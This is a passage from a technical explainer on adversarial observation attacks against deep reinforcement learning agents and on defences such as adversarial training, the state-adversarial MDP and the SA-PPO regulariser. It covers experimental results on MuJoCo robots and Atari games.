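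$$\sum_i \big[r_i + \gamma Q(s'_i,a'_i) - Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_i \max_{\hat a \text{ near } a_i} \big(Q(s_i,\hat a) - Q(s_i,a_i)\big)^2$$

The left part makes the Q-value of each step match the reward that followed plus the discounted Q-value of the next step. The right part penalises the critic when a small change in the action makes its estimate jump. Such jumps are usually errors in the network, and an attacker who relied on them would aim for drops in value that don't exist. The attacker then uses the new critic in the corrected gradient attack.

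Zhang and colleagues compared the attacks on PPO agents for three MuJoCo robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and Humanoid. They trained the agents without any defence and averaged each return over 50 episodes.

| Attack | Hopper (budget 0.075) | Walker2d (0.05) | Humanoid (0.075) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,168 | 4,620 | 5,271 |
| Random noise | 2,915 | 4,480 | 5,648 |
| Agent's own critic, $V$ | 1,799 | 4,589 | 5,495 |
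| MAD | 1,505 | 4,469 | 1,140 |
| Robust Sarsa | 779 | 914 | 1,036 |

On Walker2d and Humanoid, the attack through PPO's own critic did about as little harm as random noise. MAD drastically lowered the Humanoid agent's return but hardly changed the Walker2d agent's, although it pushed that agent's actions as far from normal as it could. With the same budget, Robust Sarsa cut the Walker2d return by 80%. The Walker2d results are the clearest evidence in these tests that changing an agent's actions is a different goal from lowering its return.

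Two agents trained the same way can differ a lot, so results from a single agent are limited evidence. In a later test on another Walker2d agent, MAD lowered the return from 4,472 to 2,869.

Robust Sarsa can underestimate the damage from an attack that continues over many steps, because its Q-value is the expected return if the agent takes one bad action and then follows its policy undisturbed. Suppose a robot walks two metres from the edge of a cliff. It can step back after a single step towards the edge, so all its actions have nearly the same Q-value and the critic is little help to the attacker. Ten such steps in a row would take the robot over the edge. To find that plan, the attacker needs to know the value of each step given that the attack continues.

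### Training an attacker by reinforcement learning

If the victim's policy doesn't change, the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment. What remains is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the attacker as the agent. At each step the attacker sees the true state $s$ and chooses an altered observation $\tilde o$ within the budget. The victim acts on it, the environment moves to a new state $s'$, and the attacker receives the victim's reward with its sign reversed, $-r$. From the attacker's point of view, the probability of reaching $s'$ is

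$$\hat p(s' \mid s, \tilde o) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde o)\; p(s' \mid s, a)$$

where $p$ describes the original environment. Every ordinary problem of this kind has an optimal policy under mild conditions. For a fixed victim, therefore, an optimal attacker exists, and the return it leaves is the lowest that any attack within the budget could cause. The attacker's own value estimates also take into account all the interference still to come, which the critic in Robust Sarsa leaves out.

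Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, illustrated this with a small grid world that contains a target and several traps. The agent chose its moves from an exact table, not a neural network, and always reached the target when not attacked. The optimal attacker, which could make the agent believe it was one cell away from its real position, repeatedly led it into a trap. So some of an agent's vulnerability comes from the policy itself. A route that passes close to traps is dangerous for any agent that can't be sure of its position, even one whose network processed its inputs perfectly.

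In larger problems nobody can compute the optimal attacker exactly, so they trained a neural network to approximate it. Later work calls this attack SA-RL. In each round of training:

1. The attacker's network reads the true state and outputs a perturbation.
2. The program clips the perturbation to the budget and gives the altered observation to the victim.
3. The victim acts, and the program records the reward with its sign reversed.
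4. After a batch of such steps, PPO updates the attacker's network. The victim's network stays the same.

Xiao and colleagues had already trained an attacking network on reversed rewards in 2019. Their version needs white-box access because it computes its training loss from the victim's value network, while SA-RL only has to run the victim and observe its rewards.

On Ant, a four-legged MuJoCo robot, an undefended PPO agent scored 5,687 without an attack, 1,759 under MAD, 268 under Robust Sarsa and −872 under SA-RL. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, the return fell from 7,117 to 489 under Robust Sarsa and −660 under SA-RL. Robust Sarsa mostly made these robots stop moving, whereas SA-RL made them run backwards. SA-RL's advantage over Robust Sarsa was smaller on Hopper (636 against 794) and Walker2d (1,086 against 1,336). The Robust Sarsa and SA-RL figures are the lowest over many settings,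 so some of their gap to MAD may come from the extra tuning. SA-RL's training is not guaranteed to find the optimal attacker, so a stronger one may exist.

SA-RL is harder to train when the observation is an image, because the attacker's network must output a number for every pixel and learn by trial and error which combinations do harm. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) proposes PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director), an attack that splits this task in two. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning on the reversed reward, selects the direction in which to push the victim's policy, for example towards "up". An "actor", which needs no training, then uses the gradient of the victim's network to find an observation within the budget that pushes the policy that way.

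In Pong with six actions, the director has to specify a change in only six probabilities. In principle, this simplification barely weakens the attack, because an altered observation affects the game only through the action it triggers. Two observations that lead to the same action probabilities are equally harmful, so the director doesn't have to learn to distinguish them. In practice, the actor may fail to find an observation that produces the specified change, since gradient steps give only an approximate solution.

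The paper describes PA-AD as generally more efficient than SA-RL and says its formulation still includes the optimal attack. However, PA-AD needs the gradient of the victim's policy, or a substitute network whose perturbations transfer to the victim. Researchers have also trained agents against both attackers to make the agents more robust.

### Preparing a perturbation in advance

Most of these attacks compute a new perturbation for every observation, which leaves little time in an Atari game, where a new frame appears about every 17 milliseconds. FGSM is fast enough, taking 1.3 milliseconds against a DQN agent on Pong in tests reported in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul and Marchal, 2021). But it alters the whole stack of frames at every decision, so the attacker would also have to rewrite the earlier frames in the agent's memory.

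Xiao and colleagues suggested averaging the gradients over the first frames of an episode and adding the resulting perturbation to all later frames. They classified this as a real-time attack, but Tekgul and Marchal found that the computation took 5.3 seconds on Pong. The attacker would have to freeze the game for that time or miss about 100 of the agent's decisions.

Their solution is to compute one universal perturbation before the episode and add it to whatever the agent sees. The attacker

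1. records the victim's observations during one episode and copies its network;
2. keeps only the observations in which the Q-values differ strongly between actions, an idea adapted from the timing rule of Lin and colleagues;
3. goes through these observations one by one and, whenever the current perturbation fails to change the action, adds the smallest further change that does;
4. clips the result to the budget and repeats until the perturbation changes the action in 95% of the observations or a limit on the number of rounds runs out.

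One version, UAP-S, uses a different pattern for each of the four frames in the stack. The other, UAP-O, adds the same pattern to every frame, so the attacker only has to alter each new frame as it arrives. For a DQN agent on Pong, preparing UAP-S took 36 seconds and preparing UAP-O took 138 seconds. Adding the finished pattern took 0.027 milliseconds.

With a budget of 0.01, the average score on Pong fell from 21 to −21 under UAP-S and −19.8 under UAP-O. On Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, it fell from 34 to 2.1 and 4.0 respectively. A change of this size would not be lost in rounding to 8 bits. Random noise within the same limits did no significant damage. A single fixed pattern can thus ruin an agent's play regardless of where the ball is, although computing that pattern required full knowledge of the network.

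The method did less well on the MuJoCo robots. The PPO agents there had no Q-values, so the attacker minimised $V$ instead, but making an observation look bad doesn't necessarily cause a bad action. These attacks needed a budget of about 0.2 to be effective. Tekgul and Marchal suggest that a universal perturbation that maximises the change in the policy's output would work better, but leave this for future work.

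### Choosing what to disturb

Two attacks from 2025 use gradients again, but change either how the attacker distributes the perturbation or what the gradient maximises. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a wheeled robot that has to avoid hazards. When the attacker spread the perturbation evenly over all the robot's sensor readings, the robot strayed a little but reached its goal. When the attacker concentrated the same perturbation budget on the readings from the front, the robot hit hazards and never reached its goal.

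Their attack, STAR, learns where to concentrate. It takes the direction of each change from the sign of the gradient, as FGSM does, and scales it with a mask:

$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot M_{\text{soft}}(s) \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_s J), \qquad M_{\text{soft}}(s) = \beta M(s) + (1-\beta)\big(1 - M(s)\big)$$

A neural network produces $M(s)$, which is 1 for the readings that matter in the current state and 0 for the others. If $\beta$ is 0.75, for example, the important readings get three quarters of the full change and the rest get one quarter. The mask selects parts of the observation, but the attacker still interferes at every step. The program trains the mask by reinforcement learning, using the negative of the victim's reward plus extra terms meant to make the victim visit a wider range of states.

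STAR comes with two theorems, one giving a necessary condition for a successful attack and the other a sufficient condition. Both depend on the sum of the changes in the probabilities of all the actions. As defined, this sum is always zero, because the probabilities add up to 1 with or without an attack. Every attack therefore meets the necessary condition, and only an attack that leaves the policy unchanged meets the sufficient one, so the case for STAR has to rest on its experiments.

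In simulations of a four-legged robot called Aliengo, STAR reduced the average reward per step by 33.9%. The best of the other attacks, a variant of FGSM that randomly transforms the input before computing the gradient, reduced it by 28.4%. On a second robot, ANYmal, the reductions were 45.4% and 38.2%. With 20 episodes for each attack, the difference on Aliengo is smaller than the typical variation between episodes. The comparison also covers only random noise and attacks developed for classifiers, so it can't show whether STAR improves on earlier attackers that learn from reward, such as SA-RL and PA-AD.

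DAPGD (distribution-aware projected gradient descent) comes from *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective* (2025). Like MAD, it looks for the observation that moves the policy's output furthest from normal, but it measures the distance differently. *CIVA* (2026), a paper on attacks against agents that learn a model of their world, gives the version for discrete actions:

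$$\max_{\delta}\; -\log \sum_a \sqrt{\pi(a \mid o)\; \pi(a \mid o+\delta)}$$

The sum is 1 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and shrinks towards 0 as they overlap less. The attacker uses PGD to maximise the Bhattacharyya distance, which grows as the sum shrinks. As with MAD, the gradient is zero at the clean observation, so the attacker has to start from a slightly different point.

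DAPGD's average reduction in reward was 18.67% higher than that of the best competing attack. The victim's policy determines how much of this improvement comes from the new distance. If the policy draws its actions from a normal distribution with a fixed covariance, the Bhattacharyya distance is a quarter of the KL divergence, so MAD and DAPGD search for the same observation. They can differ when the covariance changes with the observation or when the actions are discrete. DAPGD still shares MAD's weakness, because it maximises a change in behaviour without estimating how much that change will reduce the reward.

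### What each attack requires

The attacks differ in what the attacker must know about the victim, how much computation they take and how far ahead they look.

| Attack | Access to the victim | Preparation | Work at each step | Foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timed attack | Network weights | Choose a threshold | Optimisation, at selected steps only | How much the present choice matters |
| Luring | Network weights | Train a video predictor | Compare thousands of action sequences, then optimise | Predicted frames up to $H$ steps ahead |
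| Q-value descent | Weights of policy and critic | None | Several gradient steps | Return if the attack then stops |
| MAD, DAPGD | Policy weights | None | Several gradient steps | None |
| Robust Sarsa | Policy weights, recorded play with rewards | Train a critic | Several gradient steps | Return if the attack then stops |
| SA-RL | Ability to run the victim and see its rewards | Train an attacker | One pass through the attacker's network | Return if the attack continues |
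| PA-AD | Policy weights and rewards | Train the director | One pass through the director, then gradient steps | Return if the attack continues |
| STAR | Policy weights and rewards | Train the mask | One pass through the mask network and a gradient | Return if the attack continues |
| Universal perturbation | Network weights, one recorded episode | Seconds to minutes of computation | One addition | None |

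The timed attack alters few frames, but it uses the optimisation method of Carlini and Wagner, which Xiao and colleagues class as too slow for real time. The universal perturbation alters every frame but takes almost no time to apply.

SA-RL needs the least knowledge of the victim's network, but it would be hard to use against a system that the attacker doesn't control. The attacker has to run the victim through many episodes, feed it altered observations and read its rewards. A developer testing an agent in a simulator can do this easily. An outsider attacking a working robot would need a copy of its policy and a good simulation of its surroundings, or would have to train the attacking network on the real robot, where someone might notice the network's early mistakes.

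## Why does adversarial training for classifiers not simply carry over?

Adversarial training made image classifiers more robust, so it was the obvious defence to try on agents. In the simplest version, an attacker alters some or all of the observations during training before the agent receives them. The agent acts on what it receives, and an ordinary algorithm such as DQN or PPO learns from the results. Kos and Song retrained Pong agents this way in 2017. In later and more demanding tests, agents trained like this usually played worse than ordinarily trained agents when there was no attacker, and often played no better when there was one.

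### What happened when researchers tried it

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tested adversarial training on the three MuJoCo robots they had used to compare attacks. They trained PPO agents with an attacker active at half the steps or at every step. Each cell below gives the return without an attack, followed by the return under the most damaging of five attacks.

| Attacker active during training | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
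|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 3,168 / 734 | 4,620 / 914 | 5,271 / 884 |
| Half of the steps | 174 / 42 | −11 / −12 | 234 / 98 |
| Every step | 6 / 4 | −113 / −115 | 141 / 113 |

The agents that trained under attack never learned the task. The Hopper agent scored only 174 without an attack, so its return of 42 under attack is little evidence of its robustness.

The Atari agents failed differently. DQN agents trained with half of their frames under attack learned to play, though less well than usual. They averaged 10.1 on Pong and 25.4 on Freeway, compared with 21 and 34 for ordinary agents. Under ten-step PGD with a budget of 1/255, they still lost every point on Pong and scored 0 on Freeway, as ordinary agents did. On Bank Heist, their return under attack was 9, lower than the ordinary agent's 56.

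### Was the attack to blame?

The PPO agents trained against a weak attack, the one based on PPO's own estimate of the state value $V$, which had hardly harmed undefended Walker2d and Humanoid agents. Training against it gives an agent little practice at resisting harmful attacks.

That explains why the agents didn't become robust, but not why they failed to learn the task. An attack that barely affects a trained agent seems unlikely to stop a new one from ever learning to walk. Two other sets of results help to separate the effect of the attack from that of the training method.

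The first comes from DDPG, which learns Q-values and so doesn't need the substitute attack on $V$. Training under attack didn't make DDPG agents reliably more robust either. On Hopper, the return under the strongest attack was 606 after ordinary training, 41 after training with half of the steps under attack, and 24 after training with all of them under attack. On Ant, the corresponding returns were 142, 31 and −52. Each figure is for the median agent of 11 training runs, so a single unlucky run can't account for the pattern. It is less certain how much training under attack lowers clean return. For the agents attacked at half of the steps, the published clean returns and their spreads match those of the ordinary agents to the last digit in all five tasks, which looks like a copying error.

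The second set comes from the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues that introduced the learned attacker SA-RL. They again trained PPO agents against a critic-based attack, but this time reported the agent with median robustness out of 21. None of these agents collapsed.

| Task | Training | Clean return | Under Robust Sarsa | Under SA-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Ordinary | 3,167 | 794 | 636 |
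| Hopper | With critic attack | 2,755 | 1,219 | 291 |
| Walker2d | Ordinary | 4,472 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Walker2d | With critic attack | 4,058 | 1,713 | 733 |
| Ant | Ordinary | 5,687 | 268 | −872 |
| Ant | With critic attack | 3,469 | 1,289 | −672 |
| HalfCheetah | Ordinary | 7,117 | 489 | −660 |
| HalfCheetah | With critic attack | 5,241 | 1,602 | 447 |

Adversarial training raised the return under Robust Sarsa in all four tasks. Against SA-RL, it helped on HalfCheetah and slightly on Ant, but the Hopper and Walker2d agents did worse than agents trained without attacks. The return without an attack fell in all four tasks. The 2020 collapse from 3,168 to 174 therefore probably came from something in that particular set-up rather than from adversarial training in general. The more reliable finding is that a stronger attack can undo the protection gained by training against a weak one. On Hopper,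 an agent with the same type of network kept a return of 976 under the strongest attack after training against a learned attacker.

The Atari results fit this explanation. *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) found that DQN agents trained under attack were more robust when attacked afterwards. Zhang and colleagues report that the score under attack on Pong improved from −21 to about −5. Behzadan and Munir used single-step FGSM with a limit of 0.004, almost the same as 1/255. At that budget, agents trained with the later version of their method lost every point under ten-step PGD. The number of gradient steps most likely explains the difference, although the training set-ups also differed. Classifiers trained on FGSM examples can also be vulnerable to multi-step attacks.

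Part of the failure, then, is familiar, and a stronger attack during training should reduce it. The rest arises because an agent that can't trust its observations faces a different decision problem from the one DQN and PPO were designed to solve.

### A decision problem with false observations

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward function $R$, transition probabilities $p$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. The next state depends only on the current state and action, and the agent always knows the current state.

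Zhang and colleagues extended this model to the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), which they write as $(S, A, B, R, p, \gamma)$. The new element $B$ assigns to each state $s$ a set $B(s)$ of observations that the adversary may show in its place. This set is usually the perturbation budget, so it contains everything within $\epsilon$ of the true observation. The adversary is a function $\nu$ that picks one member of the set:

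$$\nu(s)\in B(s), \qquad a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s)), \qquad s' \sim p(\cdot \mid s,a)$$

The agent chooses its action from the false observation $\nu(s)$, but the environment transitions from the true state $s$. The model assumes that the adversary always shows the same false observation in the same state. Most gradient attacks fit this assumption because they depend only on the current observation and a network with fixed weights.

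Existing models didn't cover an adversary that alters the agent's observations. In a robust Markov decision process (MDP), the adversary changes the transition probabilities and the agent sees the true state. In a two-player Markov game, both players see the true state and both affect what happens next. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) allows for incomplete or noisy observations, but its noise follows fixed probabilities, whereas an adversary chooses the worst observation for the policy it faces.

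If the policy is fixed, one can calculate how well it does against the worst adversary. Let $\tilde V(s)$ be its expected discounted return from state $s$ under that adversary. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of each state through the values of the states that may follow:

$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\;\sum_a \pi(a\mid \hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\Big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\tilde V(s')\Big]$$

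The false observation $\hat s$ appears only inside the policy, while the reward and the next state depend on the true state $s$.

In a small problem, a program can solve this equation iteratively, starting with a value of zero for every state. In each round, it goes through all the states, computes the right-hand side for every observation allowed in that state, and keeps the lowest result. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, about 460 rounds are enough to reduce the error to a hundredth of its original size.

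Finding the best policy is harder, because the worst adversary depends on the policy. When the agent changes its behaviour, a different false observation may become the most harmful.

### An example with three states

Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the difficulty with a problem small enough to solve by hand. There are three states, $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$, and two actions. "Stay" leaves the agent where it is. "Move on" takes it from $S_1$ to $S_2$, from $S_2$ to $S_3$, and from $S_3$ back to $S_1$. The agent earns 1 for moving on from $S_1$ and 1 for staying in $S_2$ or $S_3$. Every other choice earns nothing. (The published list of transitions contains misprints, but these rules reproduce all the published values.)

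The adversary may show the agent any of the three states at any time. The discount factor is 0.99, so an agent that earns 1 at every step has a value of $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. The table gives the value of each policy from $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$ in that order.

| Policy | Without an adversary | Under the worst adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Move on in $S_1$, stay in $S_2$ and $S_3$ | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
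| Toss a fair coin at every step | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |
| Always stay | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 |

The policy that moves on in $S_1$ and stays elsewhere is optimal without an adversary. An adversary can defeat it by showing $S_2$ when the agent is in $S_1$, so that the agent stays, and showing $S_1$ when the agent is in $S_2$ or $S_3$, so that it moves on. The agent then makes the wrong choice and earns 0 at every step.

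The coin-tossing policy loses nothing, because it ignores its observations. Half of its actions are right whatever the adversary shows.

In an ordinary MDP, for every policy that chooses at random, some deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action on the same observation) does at least as well from every state. This is no longer true when an adversary can alter the observations. With two actions and three observations, there are eight deterministic policies. Six of them stay on some observations and move on for others, so the adversary can always trigger the wrong action and they earn 0. The other two are "always stay", which earns nothing from $S_1$, where the coin-flip policy earns 50, and "always move on", which does worse than the coin-flip policy from every state.

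The coin isn't the best policy either. An agent that stays with probability 0.9, whatever it observes, is just as immune to the adversary and has values of about 61, 66 and 63. In fact, no memoryless policy, meaning one that uses only the current observation, is optimal. An optimal policy must do at least as well as every other policy from every state. It would have to match the 100 that "always stay" earns from $S_2$ and $S_3$, which requires staying at every step there. Since the adversary can show any observation in $S_2$, the policy would have to stay on all three observations. It would then also stay in $S_1$ and earn 0, less than the coin.

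This result depends on requiring one policy to be best from every state. If the agent always starts in $S_2$, "always stay" is clearly best. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the usual definition of optimality probably doesn't suit SA-MDPs. The example is also extreme, because the adversary can disguise any state as any other. It proves that an optimal memoryless policy may not exist, but it doesn't show how often this happens in a game like Pong, where a budget of 1/255 can't make the ball appear to be in a very different position.

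### Learning the attacker's habits

Training against a fixed attack can go wrong in the same three-state example. Suppose the adversary always shows $S_2$ in place of $S_1$, and $S_1$ in place of the other two states. The agent can learn to reverse the attack by moving on when it sees $S_2$ and staying when it sees $S_1$. It then earns 1 at every step, so its training score looks perfect.

Without the adversary, however, this agent sees $S_1$ when it is in $S_1$, and stays there forever without earning anything. A new adversary that knows the agent's policy can also hold its return to 0 from every state. The example shows how an agent can do well under the attack it trained on, by learning to interpret that attacker's signals, but do badly under a different attack or none. Real training is less clear-cut, partly because a gradient attack changes along with the network's weights.

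Memory can help against an attacker that doesn't adapt. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues proved that if the adversary is fixed, the agent's problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), where the best policy generally depends on earlier observations and actions as well as the current observation. In the grid world where the optimal attacker had repeatedly led the agent into a trap, they used a POMDP solver to find a controller with eight memory states that almost eliminated the attacker's effect. An agent that remembers where it was and which way it moved can often tell that a reported position must be wrong.

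However, this controller was designed for one particular attacker, which had no chance to respond. Such exact methods also work only on problems much smaller than those in deep reinforcement learning. For larger problems, Zhang and colleagues gave the policy a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next.

### What an agent lacks that a classifier has

Adversarial training of a classifier relies on fixed labels. An altered photograph of a stop sign still shows a stop sign, so the correct answer is known at every training step. For an agent, the usual substitute for a label is the action it chooses given the true observation. This works if the same action is right for every state within the perturbation budget.

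It fails if two real situations lie within each other's budgets and call for different actions. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that plans its route from an inexact GPS reading. If the error is large enough, the car may be close to a wall when the reading shows it at a safe distance. As in the grid world, a better neural network wouldn't help. The car has to choose a route that is acceptable for every position consistent with the reading, and that route may not be the best for any of them. The three-state example is the extreme case, where every observation is consistent with every state. But if the policy's output changes little within the budget, the attacker can't lower the return by much, and later training methods use this fact.

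An agent's mistake also changes the state it acts from next, and so the experience it learns from, whereas a classifier's mistake affects neither the next image it receives nor its training set. A robot that falls over after one second, for example, never practises the tenth second of walking. Attacking an agent during training therefore changes the distribution of its training data as well as the individual inputs.

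This also makes the attacker's part of training take more computation. A few steps of PGD on each image separately are enough for a classifier, but finding the worst attack on an agent is itself a reinforcement learning problem, as in SA-RL, and the worst attack changes whenever the agent's policy does.

### When an attack leaves nothing to learn from

Making the attack as strong as possible during training doesn't solve the problem either, because an agent learns only from its rewards. A classifier still receives the correct label however strong the attack is, so it can always learn something. But if a Pong agent loses every point whatever it does, every game returns −21, and the algorithm can't use those returns to distinguish better actions from worse ones.

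Behzadan and Munir looked for the point at which attacks become too frequent to learn from. They trained DQN agents on Breakout and Pong until they played close to their best, then altered each observation with a fixed probability. With probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4, the return dropped and then recovered. With 0.8 and 1.0, it didn't recover before the experiment ended. *Analysis and Improvement of Adversarial Training in DQN Agents With Adversarially-Guided Exploration* (2019) reports the same pattern for CartPole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a cart. The half-and-half training that Zhang and colleagues tested on Atari falls between 0.4 and 0.8, so these experiments don't show whether its attacks were too frequent to learn from.

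Behzadan and Munir attributed the dip and recovery to DQN's memory of past experience, which has to accumulate enough altered experience before the agent can adapt. This explains the delay but not why more frequent attacks prevent recovery, since they would fill the memory with altered experience sooner. The CartPole experiment suggests that unaltered experience matters too. Under the heavier attacks, the agent's performance had early peaks, which the 2019 work attributes to clean experience still in the memory. The peaks disappeared after about 50,000 steps, once new experience had overwritten the old.

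The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) recommends starting with rare attacks so that the agent first learns the basic task, then attacking more often as it improves. It also suggests alternating between periods with and without attacks so that the agent doesn't forget how to behave under normal conditions.

### Attacks that preserve some reward

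A schedule changes how often the attacker interferes but treats all situations alike. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an attack's strength should depend on where the agent is. Their example is an agent crossing a narrow bridge. In open terrain, an attacker can corrupt nearly everything the agent observes, and the agent can still recover. The same attack on the bridge may make crossing impossible even for the best possible policy. Training should teach the agent to take a slightly longer route if one avoids the bridge; otherwise, the attack has to be weak enough for the agent to get across.

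They turn this into a condition on the attack. Let $Q^*_{\text{clean}}(s,a)$ be the highest return the agent could achieve after action $a$ in state $s$ without an attacker, and $Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a)$ the highest it could achieve under the worst attack in the budget. An attack $\xi$ is $\alpha$-reward-preserving if a policy adapted to it could achieve at least

$$Q^*_{\xi}(s,a)\;\ge\;Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\,\big(Q^*_{\text{clean}}(s,a)-Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big)$$

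The number $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent on the bridge could earn 100 without an attack and 0 under the worst one. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the attacker may only use attacks under which the agent could still earn at least 60. The agent may score far less at first, but there is a better policy for it to learn.

The choice of $\alpha$ also affects which route is best. A safer route replaces a more rewarding one roughly when its gain in worst-case return exceeds $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times its loss in clean return. With $\alpha = 0.6$, that factor is 1.5, so a detour that lowers clean return by 10 points has to raise worst-case return by more than 15. With $\alpha = 0.3$, a little over 4 is enough.

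Nobody can compute these optimal values for a large problem, so Schott and colleagues use the expected returns of a reference policy, a copy of the agent that follows its changes with a delay. They also separate the direction of the perturbation from its strength $\eta$, which is its Euclidean length. When the attack falls on observations, each training step goes as follows:

1. A gradient through the policy and its critic gives the direction that most reduces the estimated Q-value.
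2. A second critic estimates the return for 40 possible strengths, each 25% smaller than the one before.
3. The program finds the largest strength that still satisfies the condition, with the reference policy's returns in place of the optimal ones.
4. It draws the actual strength at random, in such a way that only 1% of draws exceed this limit.
5. The agent acts on the altered observation, and both the agent and the critics learn from the result.

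The random draw makes most attacks much weaker than the limit allows, averaging about a fifth of the limit. Occasional stronger attacks give the critics data about the whole range of strengths. Because the reference policy only approximates the best one, the condition no longer guarantees that the stated share of reward remains achievable.

Schott and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah. They took an agent that had trained for 20 million steps with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns Q-values together with a randomised policy, and trained it for another 30 million steps under attack. Values of $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 worked best. Agents that trained against a constant strength were robust at that strength but much less so at others. Those that trained against random strengths coped with a wider range, but their returns stayed below those of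 the agent with $\alpha = 0.6$, with or without an attack.

This is encouraging evidence that adjusting attack strength to the situation works better than fixing it in advance. But it comes from one robot and three training runs per setting, and the researchers tuned three parameters for their own method but only one for each alternative. With other attacks, agents trained for a particular strength sometimes did slightly better at that strength. The test attacks used either a single gradient step or a random direction, and none learned from reward. In the 2021 experiments, training against a critic-based attack improved Hopper and Walker2d agents' returns under Robust Sarsa but lowered them under SA-RL, so testing against a learned attacker could change the ranking here too.

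## How can training make a policy less sensitive to its observations?

An attacker has little influence over a policy that responds in nearly the same way to every observation within the perturbation budget. Several training methods aim for this directly by adding a term to the training loss, called a robustness regulariser, that penalises the policy for reacting to small changes in its observations. The agent plays on true observations, so it keeps earning rewards that it can learn from, which adversarial training can't always ensure.

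### How much return a change in behaviour can cost

Zhang and colleagues based their regulariser on a bound that they proved for the SA-MDP, their model of a decision problem with false observations. The bound measures a change in behaviour by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities:

$$D_{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_a |p(a)-q(a)|$$

Suppose a Pong agent moves "down" with probability 0.7 and "up" with probability 0.3, and a false observation changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. The distance between the two sets of probabilities is then 0.1. It is 0 when the sets are identical and 1 when no action has a nonzero probability in both.

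Let $V(s)$ be the policy's value without an attacker and $\tilde V(s)$ its value under the worst one. Then

$$\max_{s}\big[V(s)-\tilde V(s)\big]\;\le\;\alpha\,\max_{s}\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big)$$

The worst attacker can reduce the agent's return by at most a constant times the largest change in behaviour that a false observation can cause in any state.

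The published constant was slightly wrong. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found that the proof had dropped a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ from one of its two terms. The corrected constant is

$$\alpha=\frac{2\max|R|}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, it rises by 1%, from 19,802 to 20,000, which doesn't affect the argument for the method.

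The denominator is squared because the attacker can interfere at every step, and each changed action can affect all the reward that follows. At a discount factor of 0.99, each of these effects contributes a factor of 100, the discounted total of a reward of 1 at every step. The factor of 2 is needed because the formula uses only the size of the largest reward, so it has to allow for rewards of −1 as well as 1.

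The resulting bound is very loose. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 100, so no attack can reduce the return by more than 100. The bound improves on this limit only when the distance is below 100/20,000, or 0.005. For a robot that draws a single action from a normal distribution, the attack must shift the mean by less than about 1.25% of the standard deviation for the bound to be useful.

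For DQN, the distance is 0 if the preferred action stays the same and 1 if it changes, so one vulnerable state anywhere in the game raises the bound to 20,000. Andam and colleagues also prove a version that averages the distance over the states an unattacked agent visits. For DQN, this average is the share of visited states in which the attacker can change the action, with later states counting for less. This averaged bound is informative only if the share stays below 0.5%.

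So the bound gives a reason to reduce sensitivity but guarantees very little about a real agent. It also shows only that small changes in behaviour do limited damage. A large change does not necessarily do damage, as the MAD attack on Walker2d showed.

### From the bound to a training penalty

The total variation distance is hard to compute for most distributions, so for PPO Zhang and colleagues replaced it with the KL divergence, which limits it from above:

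$$D_{TV}\le\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{KL}}$$

For a normal distribution with a fixed covariance $\Sigma$, this divergence depends only on how far the mean $\mu$ moves, and the regulariser becomes

$$\mathcal R_{PPO}=\frac12\sum_{s}\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^{\!\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)$$

The bound depends on the worst state, and searching for that state is infeasible in a large problem, so the regulariser sums the penalties for the states in the latest batch of experience. Training minimises the usual PPO loss plus $\kappa\,\mathcal R_{PPO}$, where a larger $\kappa$ gives robustness more weight. The method is called SA-PPO, after the SA-MDP.

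The MAD attack searches for the same maximum that appears inside the sum. SA-PPO is therefore closely related to adversarial training against MAD, except that it uses the false observation only to compute the penalty, and the agent never acts on it. A policy that ignored its observations, like the coin-tossing policy in the three-state example, would have a penalty of zero. If $\kappa$ is too large, training drifts towards such policies. Zhang and colleagues tried six values of $\kappa$ between 0.003 and 1, and increased the perturbation budget gradually during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy* (2020) independently proposed a similar regulariser to make policies smoother.

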